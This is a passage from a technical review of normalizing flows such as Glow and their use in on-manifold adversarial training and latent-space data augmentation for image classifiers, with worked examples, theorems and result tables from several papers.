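where x̂ is the reconstructed image and Lip(G) is the largest factor by which the decoder can stretch a distance. For an additive coupling layer, Behrmann and colleagues proved that this factor has a fixed upper limit as long as the shift network's own stretching is limited. An affine layer has no limit that holds for all inputs. Its scale depends on the copied numbers, so a small change in those alters the other numbers in proportion to their size, and their size has no bound. Scales close to zero make the inverse less stable still, because it divides by them.

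They then encoded and decoded images with a published Glow model that had learned CIFAR-10. An infinite error means that the computation broke down:

| Images | Infinite error | Mean L2 error of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.000063 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0% | 0.000055 |
| Places (scenes) | 24.9% | 0.099 |
| Textures | 37.0% | 0.078 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 38.9% | 0.16 |
| Random noise, three kinds | 100% | none left |

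For practical purposes, the model's reconstructions were exact on the data it had learned. Maximum-likelihood training helps because the log-determinant term penalizes an encoder that squeezes the space around a training image. The term has no such effect far from the training images, where most of the failures occur.

Behrmann and colleagues also found failures close to the training data. With a flow trained on faces, they searched the dequantization noise around a training image and found inputs that the model could not reconstruct. Those inputs round to the same stored picture, so they could have appeared in training. They also trained their own affine Glow on CIFAR-10, and it became unstable when decoding random codes. An additive version stayed stable, and so did an affine version whose scales had to lie between 0.5 and 1. At least in that experiment, the restricted affine version fitted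 the data about as well as the ordinary one.

In on-manifold training, the decoder has to work on codes that an attack has changed. A small latent budget keeps these codes near those of real images, but nothing guarantees that the decoder is stable at every point the attack reaches. Yüksel and colleagues say that small latent perturbations recover the original data "assuming a numerically stable normalizing flow".

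### Image flows since Glow

Researchers usually compare flows by bits per dimension, the average number of bits the model would need to store each colour value. Lower is better, and raw storage takes 8. On CIFAR-10, Dinh and colleagues' model needs 3.49 and Glow needs 3.35. PixelRNN, a 2016 model that generates an image one value at a time and has no latent code, needs 3.00. Glow's best-looking faces come from codes drawn from a narrower distribution than the one used in training, because the full distribution gives noisy pictures.

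More flexible flows existed before Glow. In *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation*, Papamakarios, Pavlakou and Murray (2017) let each number's scale and shift depend on all the numbers before it, and point out that a coupling layer is a special case of this. Encoding still takes one pass, but decoding takes one pass per number, or 3,072 passes for a CIFAR-10 image. A latent attack decodes at every step, so this flow would make it impractically slow.

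Recent progress has come largely from this slower family. In *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built such a flow from transformers, the kind of network behind large language models. It works on patches of the image instead of single values. They report samples comparable in quality to those of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Their method adds noise to the training images and removes noise from the generated ones afterwards, in a step outside the invertible chain. *STARFlow* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reaches higher resolutions by running a transformer flow on an autoencoder's compressed codes, which reintroduces the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Replacing Glow with one of these models would probably give a latent attack better images, but decoding would be slower, and with STARFlow the photograph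 would no longer have an exact code.

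## What it means for a flow to represent the manifold exactly

A flow gives every image an exact latent code. Lau and colleagues conclude from this that their method has exact information about the data manifold. That is a much stronger claim, and whether it holds depends on how they define "exact".

### A condition that every bijection meets

Their Definition 1, the exact manifold assumption, concerns a fixed generator G:

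$$\forall x\in\mathcal{X},\ \exists z\in Z\ \text{such that}\ G(z)=x$$

In other words, every x in 𝒳 has a code z that G maps to x. Lau and colleagues set 𝒳 to ℝ^(H×W×C), where H, W and C are the image's height, width and number of channels. This set contains every possible array of pixel values, including television static and arrays with negative brightness, so the condition does not depend on the data.

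Any bijection meets the condition for exact representation, because it gives every image exactly one code. The simplest example is the identity map G(z) = z, which involves no learning and uses an image's list of pixel values as its code. A Glow model with random weights also meets the condition, since coupling layers are invertible whatever their networks output. Every image therefore has a code before training, and training changes which code it gets. Meeting the condition guarantees exact encoding but gives no evidence that the model has found a thin region of image space.

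A model restricted to such a region would fail the condition because most images would have no code. Even a perfect two-entry model of the printed 6 would have no code for the scan with the ink blot.

Lau and colleagues apply the assumption more loosely to OM-ImageNet, the dataset of StyleGAN reconstructions. They say they need no flow there because every image already has a code. Here x ranges over the dataset instead of all image space, and the condition carries geometric information because the images lie on the generator's thin surface. For CIFAR-10, the flow meets the condition only because it covers all of image space.

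If the flow is the identity map, the latent attack G(z + λ) is x + λ, an ordinary pixel attack. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a latent budget of 0.02 lets each value change by about 5 levels out of 255. "On-manifold" training with this flow would be ordinary adversarial training with a slightly smaller budget than usual.

### The distance a flow learns

A trained flow differs from the identity map in how it measures the distance between two images. By Lemma 1 of Lau and colleagues, an attack that changes only the code can reach exactly those images x̂ for which

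$$\|G^{-1}(\hat{x})-G^{-1}(x)\|<\eta$$

They present this as a special case of the neural perceptual threat model of Laidlaw and colleagues, which limits how far apart two images may be in a neural network's internal features. The proof requires only that G be invertible, so the lemma also holds for the identity map, whose "perceptual" distance is the difference in pixel values. How well the distance matches perception depends on what G has learned.

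For small changes, the Jacobian J describes this distance. The decoded image is still roughly x + Jλ, but a flow's J is square and invertible. A small ball of codes with radius η decodes to approximately an ellipsoid around x. Its half-axes have lengths η times the singular values of J, the factors by which J stretches its main directions. Conversely, a small pixel change δ moves the code by about J⁻¹δ.

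Maximum-likelihood training shapes the ellipsoid. It pushes the encoded images towards a standard Gaussian, which has variance 1 in every direction, so the encoder has to compress directions in which images vary a lot and stretch those in which they barely vary. The decoder does the reverse. A latent ball therefore decodes to a region that is long where the data vary and short across them. If the decoder is linear, G(z) = Az, and the data have covariance Σ = AAᵀ, the relation is exact:

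$$\|z-z'\|_2^2=(x-x')^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-x')$$

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, a standard statistical measure that counts differences in units of the data's own spread.

A curved example needs only two pixels. Let the decoder be

$$G(z_1,z_2)=(z_1,\; z_1^2+0.01\,z_2)$$

The first code entry sets the position along a parabola, and the second sets a small vertical offset from it. When both entries are standard Gaussian, the outputs form a narrow band around the curve, with a vertical standard deviation of 0.01. The code for a point (x₁, x₂) is z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 100(x₂ − x₁²).

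The code (1, 0) decodes to the point (1, 1), which lies on the curve. Adding 0.02 to both code entries and shifting the two pixels by −0.02 and +0.02 have very different results:

| | Latent change (+0.02, +0.02) | Pixel change (−0.02, +0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| New point | (1.02, 1.0406) | (0.98, 1.02) |
| Vertical distance from the curve | 0.0002 | 0.0596 |
| Code of the new point | (1.02, 0.02) | (0.98, 5.96) |
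| Largest change in a code entry | 0.02 | 5.96 |
| Largest change in a pixel | 0.0406 | 0.02 |

The latent change moves one pixel twice as far as the pixel change does, but the resulting point is about 300 times closer to the curve. Both new points have codes, so they have the same status under Definition 1. Only the latent distance distinguishes them. For the point (0.98, 1.02), that distance is about 300 times the latent budget of 0.02. Its density under the model is also about 50 million times lower than the starting point's.

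The Jacobian at the starting code is

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0.01\end{pmatrix}$$

with singular values of about 2.24 and 0.0045. A round ball of codes with radius 0.02 becomes a sliver that extends 0.045 each way along the curve and 0.00009 each way across it.

The data distribution alone does not determine the latent distance between two images. Suppose that, before decoding, a second model rotates each two-entry code about the origin by 100r radians, where r is the code's distance from the origin. The rotation leaves the Gaussian unchanged, so the second model gives every image the same density as the first. But two images whose codes were (1, 0) and (1.01, 0) in the first model have codes about 0.96 apart in the second. Glow is unlikely to learn such a rotation, though the likelihood does not rule it out.

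Even rotating the codes affects an attack with an L∞ budget, because the budget limits each entry separately. In *Characterizing Neural Manifolds' Properties and Curvatures using Normalizing Flows*, Bouss, Nestler and colleagues (2025) trained a flow on a curved two-dimensional cloud of points with two obvious main axes. After likelihood training alone, the latent axes did not follow those of the cloud.

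### Thin data in a full-dimensional model

In the parabola example, the factor 0.01 sets the thickness of the band. Replacing it with a smaller factor s fits a thin curve better, but increases z₂ for the point (0.98, 1.02) to 0.0596/s. At s = 0 the fit is perfect, but the decoder ignores z₂ and so has no inverse. A flow can therefore approximate a thin surface more and more closely, but cannot represent it exactly. Brehmer and Cranmer (2020), in *Flows for simultaneous manifold learning and density estimation*, describe what a standard flow learns as "a smeared-out version" of the surface. They add that its training does not reserve some code entries for positions on the surface and others for departures from it.

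Cornish, Caterini and colleagues (2019), in *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows*, proved that a closer approach requires more extreme stretching. They measure stretching by the bi-Lipschitz constant, the smallest M for which

$$\frac{1}{M}\|z-z'\|\le\|G(z)-G(z')\|\le M\|z-z'\|$$

holds for every pair of codes. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the region where it puts its probability. If no continuous and reversible deformation turns the support of the codes into the support of the data, a sequence of decoders can match the data ever more closely only if M grows without limit. The support of a Gaussian is the whole space, so the theorem applies to any thinner surface. For the parabola, M is at least 224 when s = 0.01 and at least 2,236 when s = 0.001.

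The theorem also applies to data in separate pieces. Suppose a one-pixel image has a value that always lies between 0 and 1 or between 10 and 11, with equal probability. A continuous decoder must also output the values between 1 and 10. If it does so as the code moves from −0.01 to 0.01, it stretches distances there by a factor of 450, and about 0.8% of random codes decode to values that never occur in the data. A latent change of 0.02 can then move an image from one cluster to the other. If the clusters were two classes of photograph, an attack allowed a latent change of that size could change the true label.

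Glow can still fit its data closely. Cornish and colleagues point out that most flows in use have no cap on M, and the theorem allows such flows to approximate a thin or broken-up target arbitrarily well. The difficulty is numerical. Behrmann and colleagues propose limiting the stretching to remedy unstable inverses, but this also reduces the range of data that the flow can match. A corollary in Cornish and colleagues' paper extends the result to data that only nearly lie on a thin set, so the flow still needs strong stretching when the data contain a little noise.

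For photographs, dequantization sets a minimum thickness for the training data, because it adds uniform noise one level wide, with a standard deviation of 0.29 levels in every direction of image space. Suppose one code entry controlled a direction in which only this noise varied. The encoder would have to turn each level into about 3.5 units of code. A change of 8 levels in that direction would move the entry by 28, while a latent budget of 0.02 would allow a change of less than a hundredth of a level. Photographs also contain camera noise, so the contrast should be smaller in a real flow.

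In some scientific data, every sample satisfies an equation exactly, such as a conservation law, so the samples lie on a lower-dimensional surface. Keegan and Ruthotto (2026), in *Manifold-Aware Perturbations for Constrained Generative Modeling*, explain that no invertible map exists between such data and a full-dimensional Gaussian, and that the log-determinants explode during training. They add random noise to each training sample, only in directions perpendicular to the surface. They then train an ordinary generative model on the noisy samples and project its outputs back to the nearest point on the surface.

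Noise in all directions would also shift samples along the surface and distort their distribution. With perpendicular noise, Keegan and Ruthotto prove that projection recovers the original distribution exactly if the surface is flat. If it is curved, they bound the error by

$$C_1\,e^{-C_2r^2/\sigma^2}$$

where σ is the size of the noise, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and r is any distance below the surface's reach. Within its reach, every point has a single nearest point on the surface. Their flow experiments used both Real NVP and Glow, on three-dimensional points lying on a plane and on a sphere. The method needs the equation of the surface to find the perpendicular directions, and photographs come with no such equation.

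### High density on unfamiliar images

Defining a flow's manifold as the set of images to which the model gives high density works badly, because a flow can give higher density to images unlike its training data than to images like it. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and compared the densities it gave to CIFAR-10 images and to images from other datasets. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random CIFAR-10 image gets a higher density than a random image from the other dataset. Guessing scores 50%. The score was 52.9% against celebrity faces and 5.5% against house numbers, so the house number had the higher density in more than 94% of pairs.

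Kirichenko and colleagues trace this to the coupling layers. Likelihood training rewards large scale factors because they raise the log-determinant. But large factors also push the code far from the origin, unless the layer's shift first cancels most of the value being scaled. The layer's networks therefore learn to predict the half of the image that the layer changes from the half it leaves unchanged. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a network can do this largely by copying neighbours, which works as well on images of house numbers as on images of frogs. Images with large plain areas are easiest to predict and get the highest densities.

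Layers can also pass information to one another. In one experiment, each layer of a flow trained only on pictures of clothing predicted the top half of the image from the bottom half, or the reverse. When the flow was given a handwritten digit, the first layer predicted poorly, but the later layers were almost perfect. The first layer had encoded information about one half of the digit in the other half, where the next layer could use it.

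The codes look like faint copies of the images, with visible outlines. Kirichenko and colleagues took a flow trained on faces and randomized the code entries for a 10 × 10 square in the middle of an image. The rest of the image stayed almost unchanged, even for house numbers and CIFAR-10 images, and a face appeared in the square.

A more accurate fit to the training images would not necessarily help. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite set of other images, there is a second density that matches the first at every training image and is arbitrarily high at the others. The proof moves probability from regions between the training images to the chosen images. Both densities have the same training score, so the flow's architecture largely determines which images count as unfamiliar. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to raise the density of CIFAR-10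 and lower that of house numbers, it separated the two datasets clearly, but faces still received densities similar to CIFAR-10's.

On-manifold training takes small steps from training images, so it never has to compare a frog with a house number. But these experiments suggest what the learned distance measures. A model that predicts pixels from their neighbours should give noise a large latent distance and smooth changes a small one, whatever the picture shows. A small latent step from a picture of a frog would then preserve the local texture of a photograph, but the picture would still show a frog mainly because the step is small.

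### Flows that learn a thin surface

Brehmer and Cranmer designed the manifold-learning flow to represent a surface of lower dimension. It splits the code of an invertible model G into two parts: u gives the position on the surface, and v gives the departure from it. The decoder uses only u:

$$g(u)=G(u,0)$$

To encode an image, the model computes G⁻¹(x) and discards v. Encoding and decoding are exact inverses for images on the surface. Encoding and then decoding any other image projects it onto the surface, with some reconstruction error.

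With the parabola's G, the point (0.98, 1.02) has the position u = 0.98 and decodes to (0.98, 0.9604). The manifold-learning flow loses the difference of 0.0596 in the second coordinate, which the full flow keeps. In adversarial training with a manifold-learning flow, the attack therefore starts from a cleaned-up version of the photograph, as it does with VAEs and GANs.

Likelihood training alone also fails to find the surface. Brehmer and Cranmer illustrate this with points spread along a vertical axis and a model whose surface is a straight line at an adjustable angle. If the line is horizontal, every point projects to the same spot, where the density grows without limit as the fitted Gaussian narrows. Maximizing likelihood therefore selects the worst possible line. To avoid this, they train the surface on reconstruction error and use likelihood only to train the density on it.

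On a curved surface in three dimensions, samples from a standard flow lay 0.005 from the true surface on average. Samples from the manifold-learning flow averaged 0.002 when training alternated between the two tasks, but 0.009 when it finished one before starting the other. Another comparison used face images generated by varying only 2 or 64 of StyleGAN's code entries. On a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, the manifold-learning flow scored 43.9 with 2 entries and 20.8 with 64, compared with 58.3 and 24.0 for the standard flow.

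On real photographs of faces, however, the standard flow produced the most realistic images. Brehmer and Cranmer suspect that 512 may have been a poor choice of dimension for the lower-dimensional surface, and they leave open whether real faces lie on such a surface. The clear gains in image quality came on data constructed to lie on one.

Later work on these injective flows, whose codes are smaller than their images, is mostly about how to build and train them. *Learning Geometry and Topology via Multi-Chart Flows* (2025) uses several maps for one surface, since a single map cannot cover a shape such as a sphere. *Random Projection Flows for Efficient Manifold Density Estimation* (2025) reduces the dimension with random projections. *NAE* (2026) treats the equal size of images and codes as a limitation of standard flows. It also analyses how the reconstruction objective interacts with the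 rest of training in models that combine a flow with an autoencoder.

Another approach keeps the flow fully invertible but trains it to describe the surface with only some of the code entries. *Joint Manifold Learning and Density Estimation Using Normalizing Flows* (Razavi, Mehmanchi and colleagues, 2022) does this by adding a penalty to the likelihood. Bouss and colleagues set all but the first few code entries to zero, decode the result, and add the reconstruction error to the training loss. In their two-axis example, the latent axes then followed the data. They mainly applied the method to 774-channel recordings of brain activity in macaques.

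*NFMap* (Gaspar, 2026) splits the code into a two-dimensional map for plotting data and a residual that holds everything else. The flow penalizes any loss of volume, so when training narrows the residual, the variance it loses has to move into the map.

A flow of this type could support a different latent attack, G(u + λ, v), which changes only the image's position along the surface, u, and keeps its offset from the surface, v. The attack would start from the exact photograph and preserve its ink blots and camera noise. Lau and colleagues instead let the attack change every entry of the code.

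This works only if v holds none of the variation along the manifold, and giving v a narrow distribution does not ensure that. Brehmer and Cranmer tested such a flow on faces generated by varying two StyleGAN latent variables. The flow encoded most of the variation in v, so it produced the same face repeatedly when v was set to zero.

### What adversarial training needs from a flow

The best defence of the flow approach is that adversarial training may not need a thin surface. The training uses the flow only to encode an image and decode an altered code. It doesn't draw random samples or compute densities, so it can work even if the flow assigns too high a density to images of house numbers.

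Exact codes are clearly useful here because they reconstruct training images without error, preserving the blemishes and noise that test photographs also have. The thickness of a flow's band may also do little harm. In the parabola example, the latent attack strays 0.0002 from the curve, which hardly matters if the data scatter around it by 0.01. For training, it may be enough that a small latent budget allows the changes seen in real images and excludes most of the noise a pixel attack would add.

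On this view, a flow's codes are exact because it is invertible, and the distance between them is useful because of training. Definition 1 covers only the codes and holds equally for a good flow and a useless one, so it cannot explain why one flow would help a classifier more than another. When Lau and colleagues compare a flow with a GAN, both the distance and the exactness of the codes change. One could test the distance separately, without training a classifier, by making two copies of each photograph, one with a natural change such as a slight shift or different lighting, and one with noise that alters the pixels by the same amount. The test is whether the flow places the noisy copy farther from the original.

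## Training on perturbed latent codes alone

Yüksel and colleagues used a flow to raise clean accuracy, not to defend a classifier. They treated latent perturbation as a form of data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image. Ordinary augmentation follows rules chosen by people, such as mirroring the image or, more recently, blanking out a random square (Cutout) or blending two images and their labels in the same proportion (mixup). A flow instead learns from the images which changes are plausible. Yüksel and colleagues trained the flow first, then trained the classifier on images the flow had altered.

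### Random and adversarial changes

Both of their methods encode a training image x_i as z_i, add a change λ, decode G(z_i + λ), and train the classifier on the result with the original label. The simpler method uses Gaussian noise:

$$\lambda=\Pi(\eta\,n),\qquad n\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

With an L∞ budget, Π clips each entry to between −η and η, which changes about a third of the entries. With an L2 budget, it rescales the vector to length η. The main CIFAR-10 experiment used an L∞ budget of 0.25.

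The adversarial method looks for the change within the budget that raises the classifier's loss most, as in earlier on-manifold training. The search starts from a random change and repeats a normalized gradient step. For an L2 budget, the step is

$$\lambda_{j}=\Pi\left(\lambda_{j-1}+\alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\right),\qquad g=\nabla_{\lambda}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(G(z_i+\lambda_{j-1})),y_i\big)$$

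and Π now shortens λ to length η if it has become too long. On CIFAR-10 the budget η was 1.0, the step α was 0.5, and the search took three steps.

In a made-up example with a two-entry code, the current change is (0.6, 0.6) and the gradient is (0.004, 0.003). Dividing the gradient by its length, 0.005, gives (0.8, 0.6). With a step size of 0.5, the step is (0.4, 0.3) and the new change is (1.0, 0.9). Its length is 1.35, which exceeds the budget of 1, so Π scales it back to (0.74, 0.67).

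For an L∞ budget, the method replaces g/‖g‖₂ with sign(g) and clips each entry, as pixel PGD does. The sign step moves all 3,072 entries by the same amount, whereas the L2 step moves each entry in proportion to its gradient, so the entries that affect the loss most move furthest.

Random noise is cheaper, because it needs only one decoding per image, while the search needs one at every step.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

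The classifier was a ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 layers. The figures are clean accuracies in per cent on the full test set, after training on either all 50,000 training images or a fixed 5% of them:

| Method | 5% of the data | Full data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no augmentation | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| Standard, with shifts and mirroring | 64.1 | 95.2 |
| VAE-GAN latent training | 58.9 | 94.2 |
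| Cutout | 66.8 | 96.0 |
| Mixup | 73.4 | 95.9 |
| Random latent noise | 70.1 | 96.3 |
| Adversarial latent changes | 80.4 | 96.6 |

Cutout, mixup and the two flow methods also used shifts and mirroring, so the second row is their baseline. Adversarial latent training cut the error rate from 4.8% to 3.4% on the full data and from 35.9% to 19.6% on 5% of the data. Random noise beat Cutout in both settings but did worse than mixup on 5% of the data. A smaller network, ResNet-20, showed the same pattern on 5% of the data, with an accuracy of 65.6% for standard training, 72.7% for random noise and 77.1% for adversarial changes.

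The gaps between the best methods on the full data are too small to rank them. Yüksel and colleagues report one CIFAR-10 figure per setting, with no measure of how much results vary between runs. Their random-noise results suggest that this variation matters. Clipped noise with an L∞ budget of 0.25 has an L2 length of about 10 across 3,072 entries, so it is nearly the same perturbation as noise with an L2 budget of exactly 10. Yet the L∞ noise scored 96.3% and the L2 noise 95.8%. Adversarial training's 0.3-point lead over random noise could therefore be chance. Its 1.4-point lead over standard training is more convincing, and the differences with 5% of the data are far larger.

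Doubling the latent budget to 2.0, with larger steps, made the training images so difficult that the classifier reached only 89.1% accuracy on them, though it still scored 95.8% on the test set. Switching to weaker attacks later in training gave 96.7%, the best result in the paper. By contrast, training on pixel PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.03 lowered clean accuracy to 86.3%. Lau and colleagues later reported 96.9% for a version of their method without pixel changes.

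*Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) reports a similar advantage for latent changes in a different task, detecting AI-generated images. Training with adversarial changes to an image generator's starting code raised a detector's generalization score from 79.19 to 94.63, while training on pixel attacks raised it much less.

### The VAE-GAN comparison

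On-manifold training with a VAE-GAN lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, by one percentage point on the full data and by more than five on the 5% subset. Yüksel and colleagues suspect that the approximate encoding and decoding caused the drop. They ran Stutz and colleagues' published code with its settings for celebrity faces, because it had none for CIFAR-10. A latent code of 25 entries may be too short for such varied photographs.

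The VAE-GANs had another disadvantage, since they trained without the shifts and mirroring that the flow had seen. A second comparison on 5% of the data removed this augmentation from both the generators and the classifiers:

| Method | Accuracy without augmentation |
|---|---|
| Standard | 49.8 |
| VAE-GAN latent training | 49.4 |
| Random latent noise | 54.9 |
| Adversarial latent changes | 58.2 |

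Training with the VAE-GAN now did almost no harm, and adversarial training with the flow gained 8.4 points instead of 16.3. The flow was still clearly better, but the main table overstates the harm done by approximate encoding. Yüksel and colleagues leave it to future work to separate the effect of exact coding from that of a better generative model.

### What the flow saw in the low-data tests

On FashionMNIST, the classifier trained on 600, 2,400, 6,000 or 50,000 images, while the flow always trained on the full dataset, to match the set-up of Stutz and colleagues. This changes what the low-data results mean, because the flow had learned from images withheld from the classifier.

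The FashionMNIST flow was also conditional: it received each image's class label along with the image, so it could learn from labels that the classifier never saw. Random noise did about as well as standard training in these tests. Adversarial changes did better at every training set size, averaged over three runs, though the gain shrank as the set grew. On MNIST, where the classifier used all the data, adversarial changes raised accuracy from 99.24% to 99.43%.

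For the 5% runs on CIFAR-10, the paper does not specify whether the flow, which used no labels, trained on the same 2,500 images or on all 50,000. If it trained on all 50,000, the 80.4% result came from learning on 2,500 labelled and 47,500 unlabelled images. This setting is useful because photographs are often cheap and labels expensive, but Cutout and mixup had only the 2,500 images. A fair comparison would then be with another method that also learns from unlabelled images.

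### Flows trained on other photographs

Two further experiments trained the flow on CIFAR-10 and the classifier on a small part of another dataset. On 10% of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of similar small photographs, standard training reached 36.4% accuracy. Training with random noise reached 42.3% at its best setting, and training with adversarial changes reached 45.0%. The classifier had no CIFAR-10 labels, but it benefited indirectly from the CIFAR-10 images through the flow.

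The results on SVHN, the house-number dataset, are more surprising. The classifier trained on 5% of SVHN, with a flow that had learned either SVHN or CIFAR-10:

| Flow trained on | Random latent noise | Adversarial latent changes |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 84.9 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0 | 90.5 |

Standard training reached 81.2%. A flow trained on animals and vehicles helped the digit classifier more than a flow trained on digits. The random noise had the same latent budget with both flows, although that budget can produce different pixel changes in each.

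Yüksel and colleagues suggest that the transfer may work because flows code images exactly. Since a flow is invertible, it decodes any neighbourhood of a code to a neighbourhood of the original image, in principle even when that image is unlike the flow's training data. In practice this requires numerical stability. Behrmann and colleagues tested a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, and it reconstructed images of house numbers as accurately as CIFAR-10 images. But exact coding can't explain why the CIFAR-10 flow did better, since both flows code images exactly.

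Kirichenko and colleagues offer a more likely explanation for the transfer. They found that flows learn local pixel correlations and general transformations that are not specific to their training images. Such a flow could vary the lighting or texture of a house number without having learned anything about digits. If so, at least part of the benefit comes from realistic image changes in general, and the flow need not have learned the manifold of the data being classified.

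### Large changes that look natural

Latent changes alter the pixels more than pixel attacks do, but disturb the statistics of the images less. Yüksel and colleagues measured this disturbance with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), for which lower is better. A pretrained network called Inception turns every image into a list of features. FID then compares the mean m and covariance C of the features in two sets of images:

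$$\mathrm{FID}=\|m-m'\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(C+C'-2(CC')^{1/2}\big)$$

One set was the CIFAR-10 training data and the other contained altered images. The pixel changes are averages over test images, with values scaled from 0 to 1:

| Alteration | FID | L2 pixel change | L∞ pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel PGD, L∞ budget 0.03 | 23.61 | 1.13 | 0.03 |
| Random latent noise | 3.71 | 4.18 | 0.41 |
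| Adversarial latent changes | 3.65 | 4.61 | 0.44 |

The adversarial latent change is about four times as large as the pixel attack in L2 distance, and its largest change to any one value is about 112 levels out of 255. Neither distance measures the pattern of the changes. Brightening every value in a photograph by 21 levels produces an L2 change of about 4.6, but the scene only looks slightly better lit. Moving the edge of a black tyre by one pixel against a pale road can change some values by more than 112 levels. Pixel PGD changes each value by only a few levels, but the changes form fine noise that photographs rarely contain.

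The sizes also show how differently the two latent methods use the code. Random noise has an L2 length of about 10 in latent space and produces a pixel change of 4.18. The adversarial change has a length of at most 1 and produces a slightly larger one. Relative to its length, it therefore moves the pixels about eleven times as far. The chain rule gives a reason, because the gradient with respect to the code is

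$$\nabla_\lambda\mathcal{L}=J^{\top}\nabla_x\mathcal{L}$$

which favours directions that the decoder stretches. In a well-trained flow, these should be the directions in which photographs vary most.

In the paper's sample pictures, both kinds of latent change follow the content of the image. One adversarial change hides a car's windows, which Yüksel and colleagues suggest might force the classifier to learn the car's shape instead. A few pictures can't establish that this happens often.

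The low FID scores also lack a suitable baseline. The paper lists StyleGAN at 2.92 and BigGAN at 14.73, but those models generate images from random noise, while the latent methods start from real photographs. The paper gives no score for the unaltered test photographs, which would show how much of the 3.65 the perturbation adds.

### When the true label might change

FID cannot detect a changed label. If an attack turned every frog into a convincing dog and every dog into a convincing frog, every label for those two classes would be wrong, but the score would stay low because the overall set of images would look much the same.

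Yüksel and colleagues argue that exact encoding preserves the label under small perturbations. Exact encoding does ensure that an unchanged latent code decodes to the original image, and because the decoder is continuous, a small enough change to the code changes the image only slightly. But this does not show that a budget of 1.0 is small enough to preserve the label of a given photograph. The CIFAR-10 flow was trained without labels, so its training gave it no information about which images are cars and which are trucks.

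The danger is greatest for images that already lie near such a boundary, and for datasets where a small stroke separates two classes, as it does for some digits. Adversarial search makes the problem worse than random noise does because it selects perturbations that raise the loss. If the classifier recognizes trucks, turning a car into a truck is an effective way to raise the loss for the label "car".

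Researchers who test image classifiers have encountered this problem with other generative models. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) examined tools that create test images, including some that change latent codes. Automated checks accepted the images from generative models, but people found some of them unrecognizable or assigned them to a different class. One latent-space tool preserved labels poorly on SVHN, probably, according to the paper, because it let the generator's internal values leave the range observed during training.

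Human judgement is a more direct test of whether the labels stayed correct. For *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024), 364 people judged images that had fooled a classifier, with two people assessing each image. Yüksel and colleagues report no comparable check. The higher test accuracy is indirect evidence that most labels stayed correct, since training on many wrong labels would normally lower it, but a minority could still be wrong. The classifier's difficulty with the larger budget of 2.0 could be due to changed labels or harder images.

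### Accuracy under attack

Yüksel and colleagues also attacked trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with their own latent perturbations. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Trained on | Random latent noise | Adversarial latent attack |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary images | 90.5 | 58.8 |
| pixel PGD | 76.9 | 36.2 |
| random latent noise | 94.1 | 71.2 |
| adversarial latent changes | 94.6 | 76.4 |

Training on random noise provided most of the protection without any search for adversarial perturbations. Pixel PGD training left the classifier more vulnerable than ordinary training did. The PGD-trained classifier's lower clean accuracy explains only part of the gap, since the attack reduced its accuracy by about 49 points, compared with about 36 for the ordinary classifier.

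Lin and colleagues found the reverse on OM-ImageNet, where pixel training gave slight protection against latent attacks. Their attack was much stronger, taking 50 steps and reducing an ordinary classifier's accuracy to almost zero. It also used a different generator and an L∞ budget. Pixel training may therefore help or hurt depending on which latent changes the attacker can make. Yüksel and colleagues tested only the three-step attack used in training, so the 76.4% accuracy could fall considerably under an attack with more steps.

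The paper's main tables report generalization, and it doesn't report accuracy under pixel attacks for any classifier. Lau and colleagues state that latent perturbations from a flow cannot provide robustness to L_p attacks, which limit the size of the pixel change, but they report no test of these attacks on a classifier trained on latent perturbations alone.

The closest measurement comes from Lin and colleagues, who used StyleGAN codes. Their classifier trained on five-step latent perturbations scored 21.7% against a single large gradient step in pixel space, compared with 2.6% for an ordinary classifier. The latent-trained classifier scored only 0.3% against 50 steps of PGD with the same pixel budget. Latent training with a flow could also look partly robust if tested only against a weak pixel attack.

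## Perturbing the latent code and the pixels together

Lin and colleagues trained on two altered copies of each image, one with changed pixels and one with a changed latent code. Lau and colleagues put both changes into a single copy. They call the set of images an attacker can reach this way the joint space threat model (JSTM).

### The joint space threat model

The attacker encodes the image x, changes the code by λ, decodes the result, and then adds a pixel change δ:

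$$\max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty<\eta,\;\|\delta\|_\infty<\varepsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\Big(f_\theta\big(G(G^{-1}(x)+\lambda)+\delta\big),\,y\Big)$$

On CIFAR-10, Lau and colleagues use a latent budget η of 0.02 and an image budget ε of 8/255.

If λ is zero, the flow decodes the unchanged code back to x, so the result is x + δ, as in ordinary adversarial training. This requires the flow's exact inverse, since a GAN would return only a reconstruction of x. If δ is zero, the formula reduces to the latent-only search.

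The joint model contains every image that either attack can reach alone, and many that neither can. Suppose a classifier scores the correct label 1.0 higher than any other. The best pixel change reduces this gap by 0.6 and the best latent change reduces it by 0.7, so both attacks fail. If the effects add up, the joint attack reduces the gap by 1.3 and succeeds. Lin and colleagues' training minimizes the sum of the two separate worst-case losses, and this sum can be low even for a classifier that the joint attack fools.

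For small changes, the contributions of the two parts are easy to calculate. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and J the decoder's Jacobian. The altered image is approximately x + Jλ + δ, and the largest possible rise in the loss is about

$$\eta\,\|J^{\top}g\|_1+\varepsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The parabola decoder G(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₁² + 0.01 z₂) shows how this depends on the direction of g. At the point (1, 1), with the CIFAR-10 budgets:

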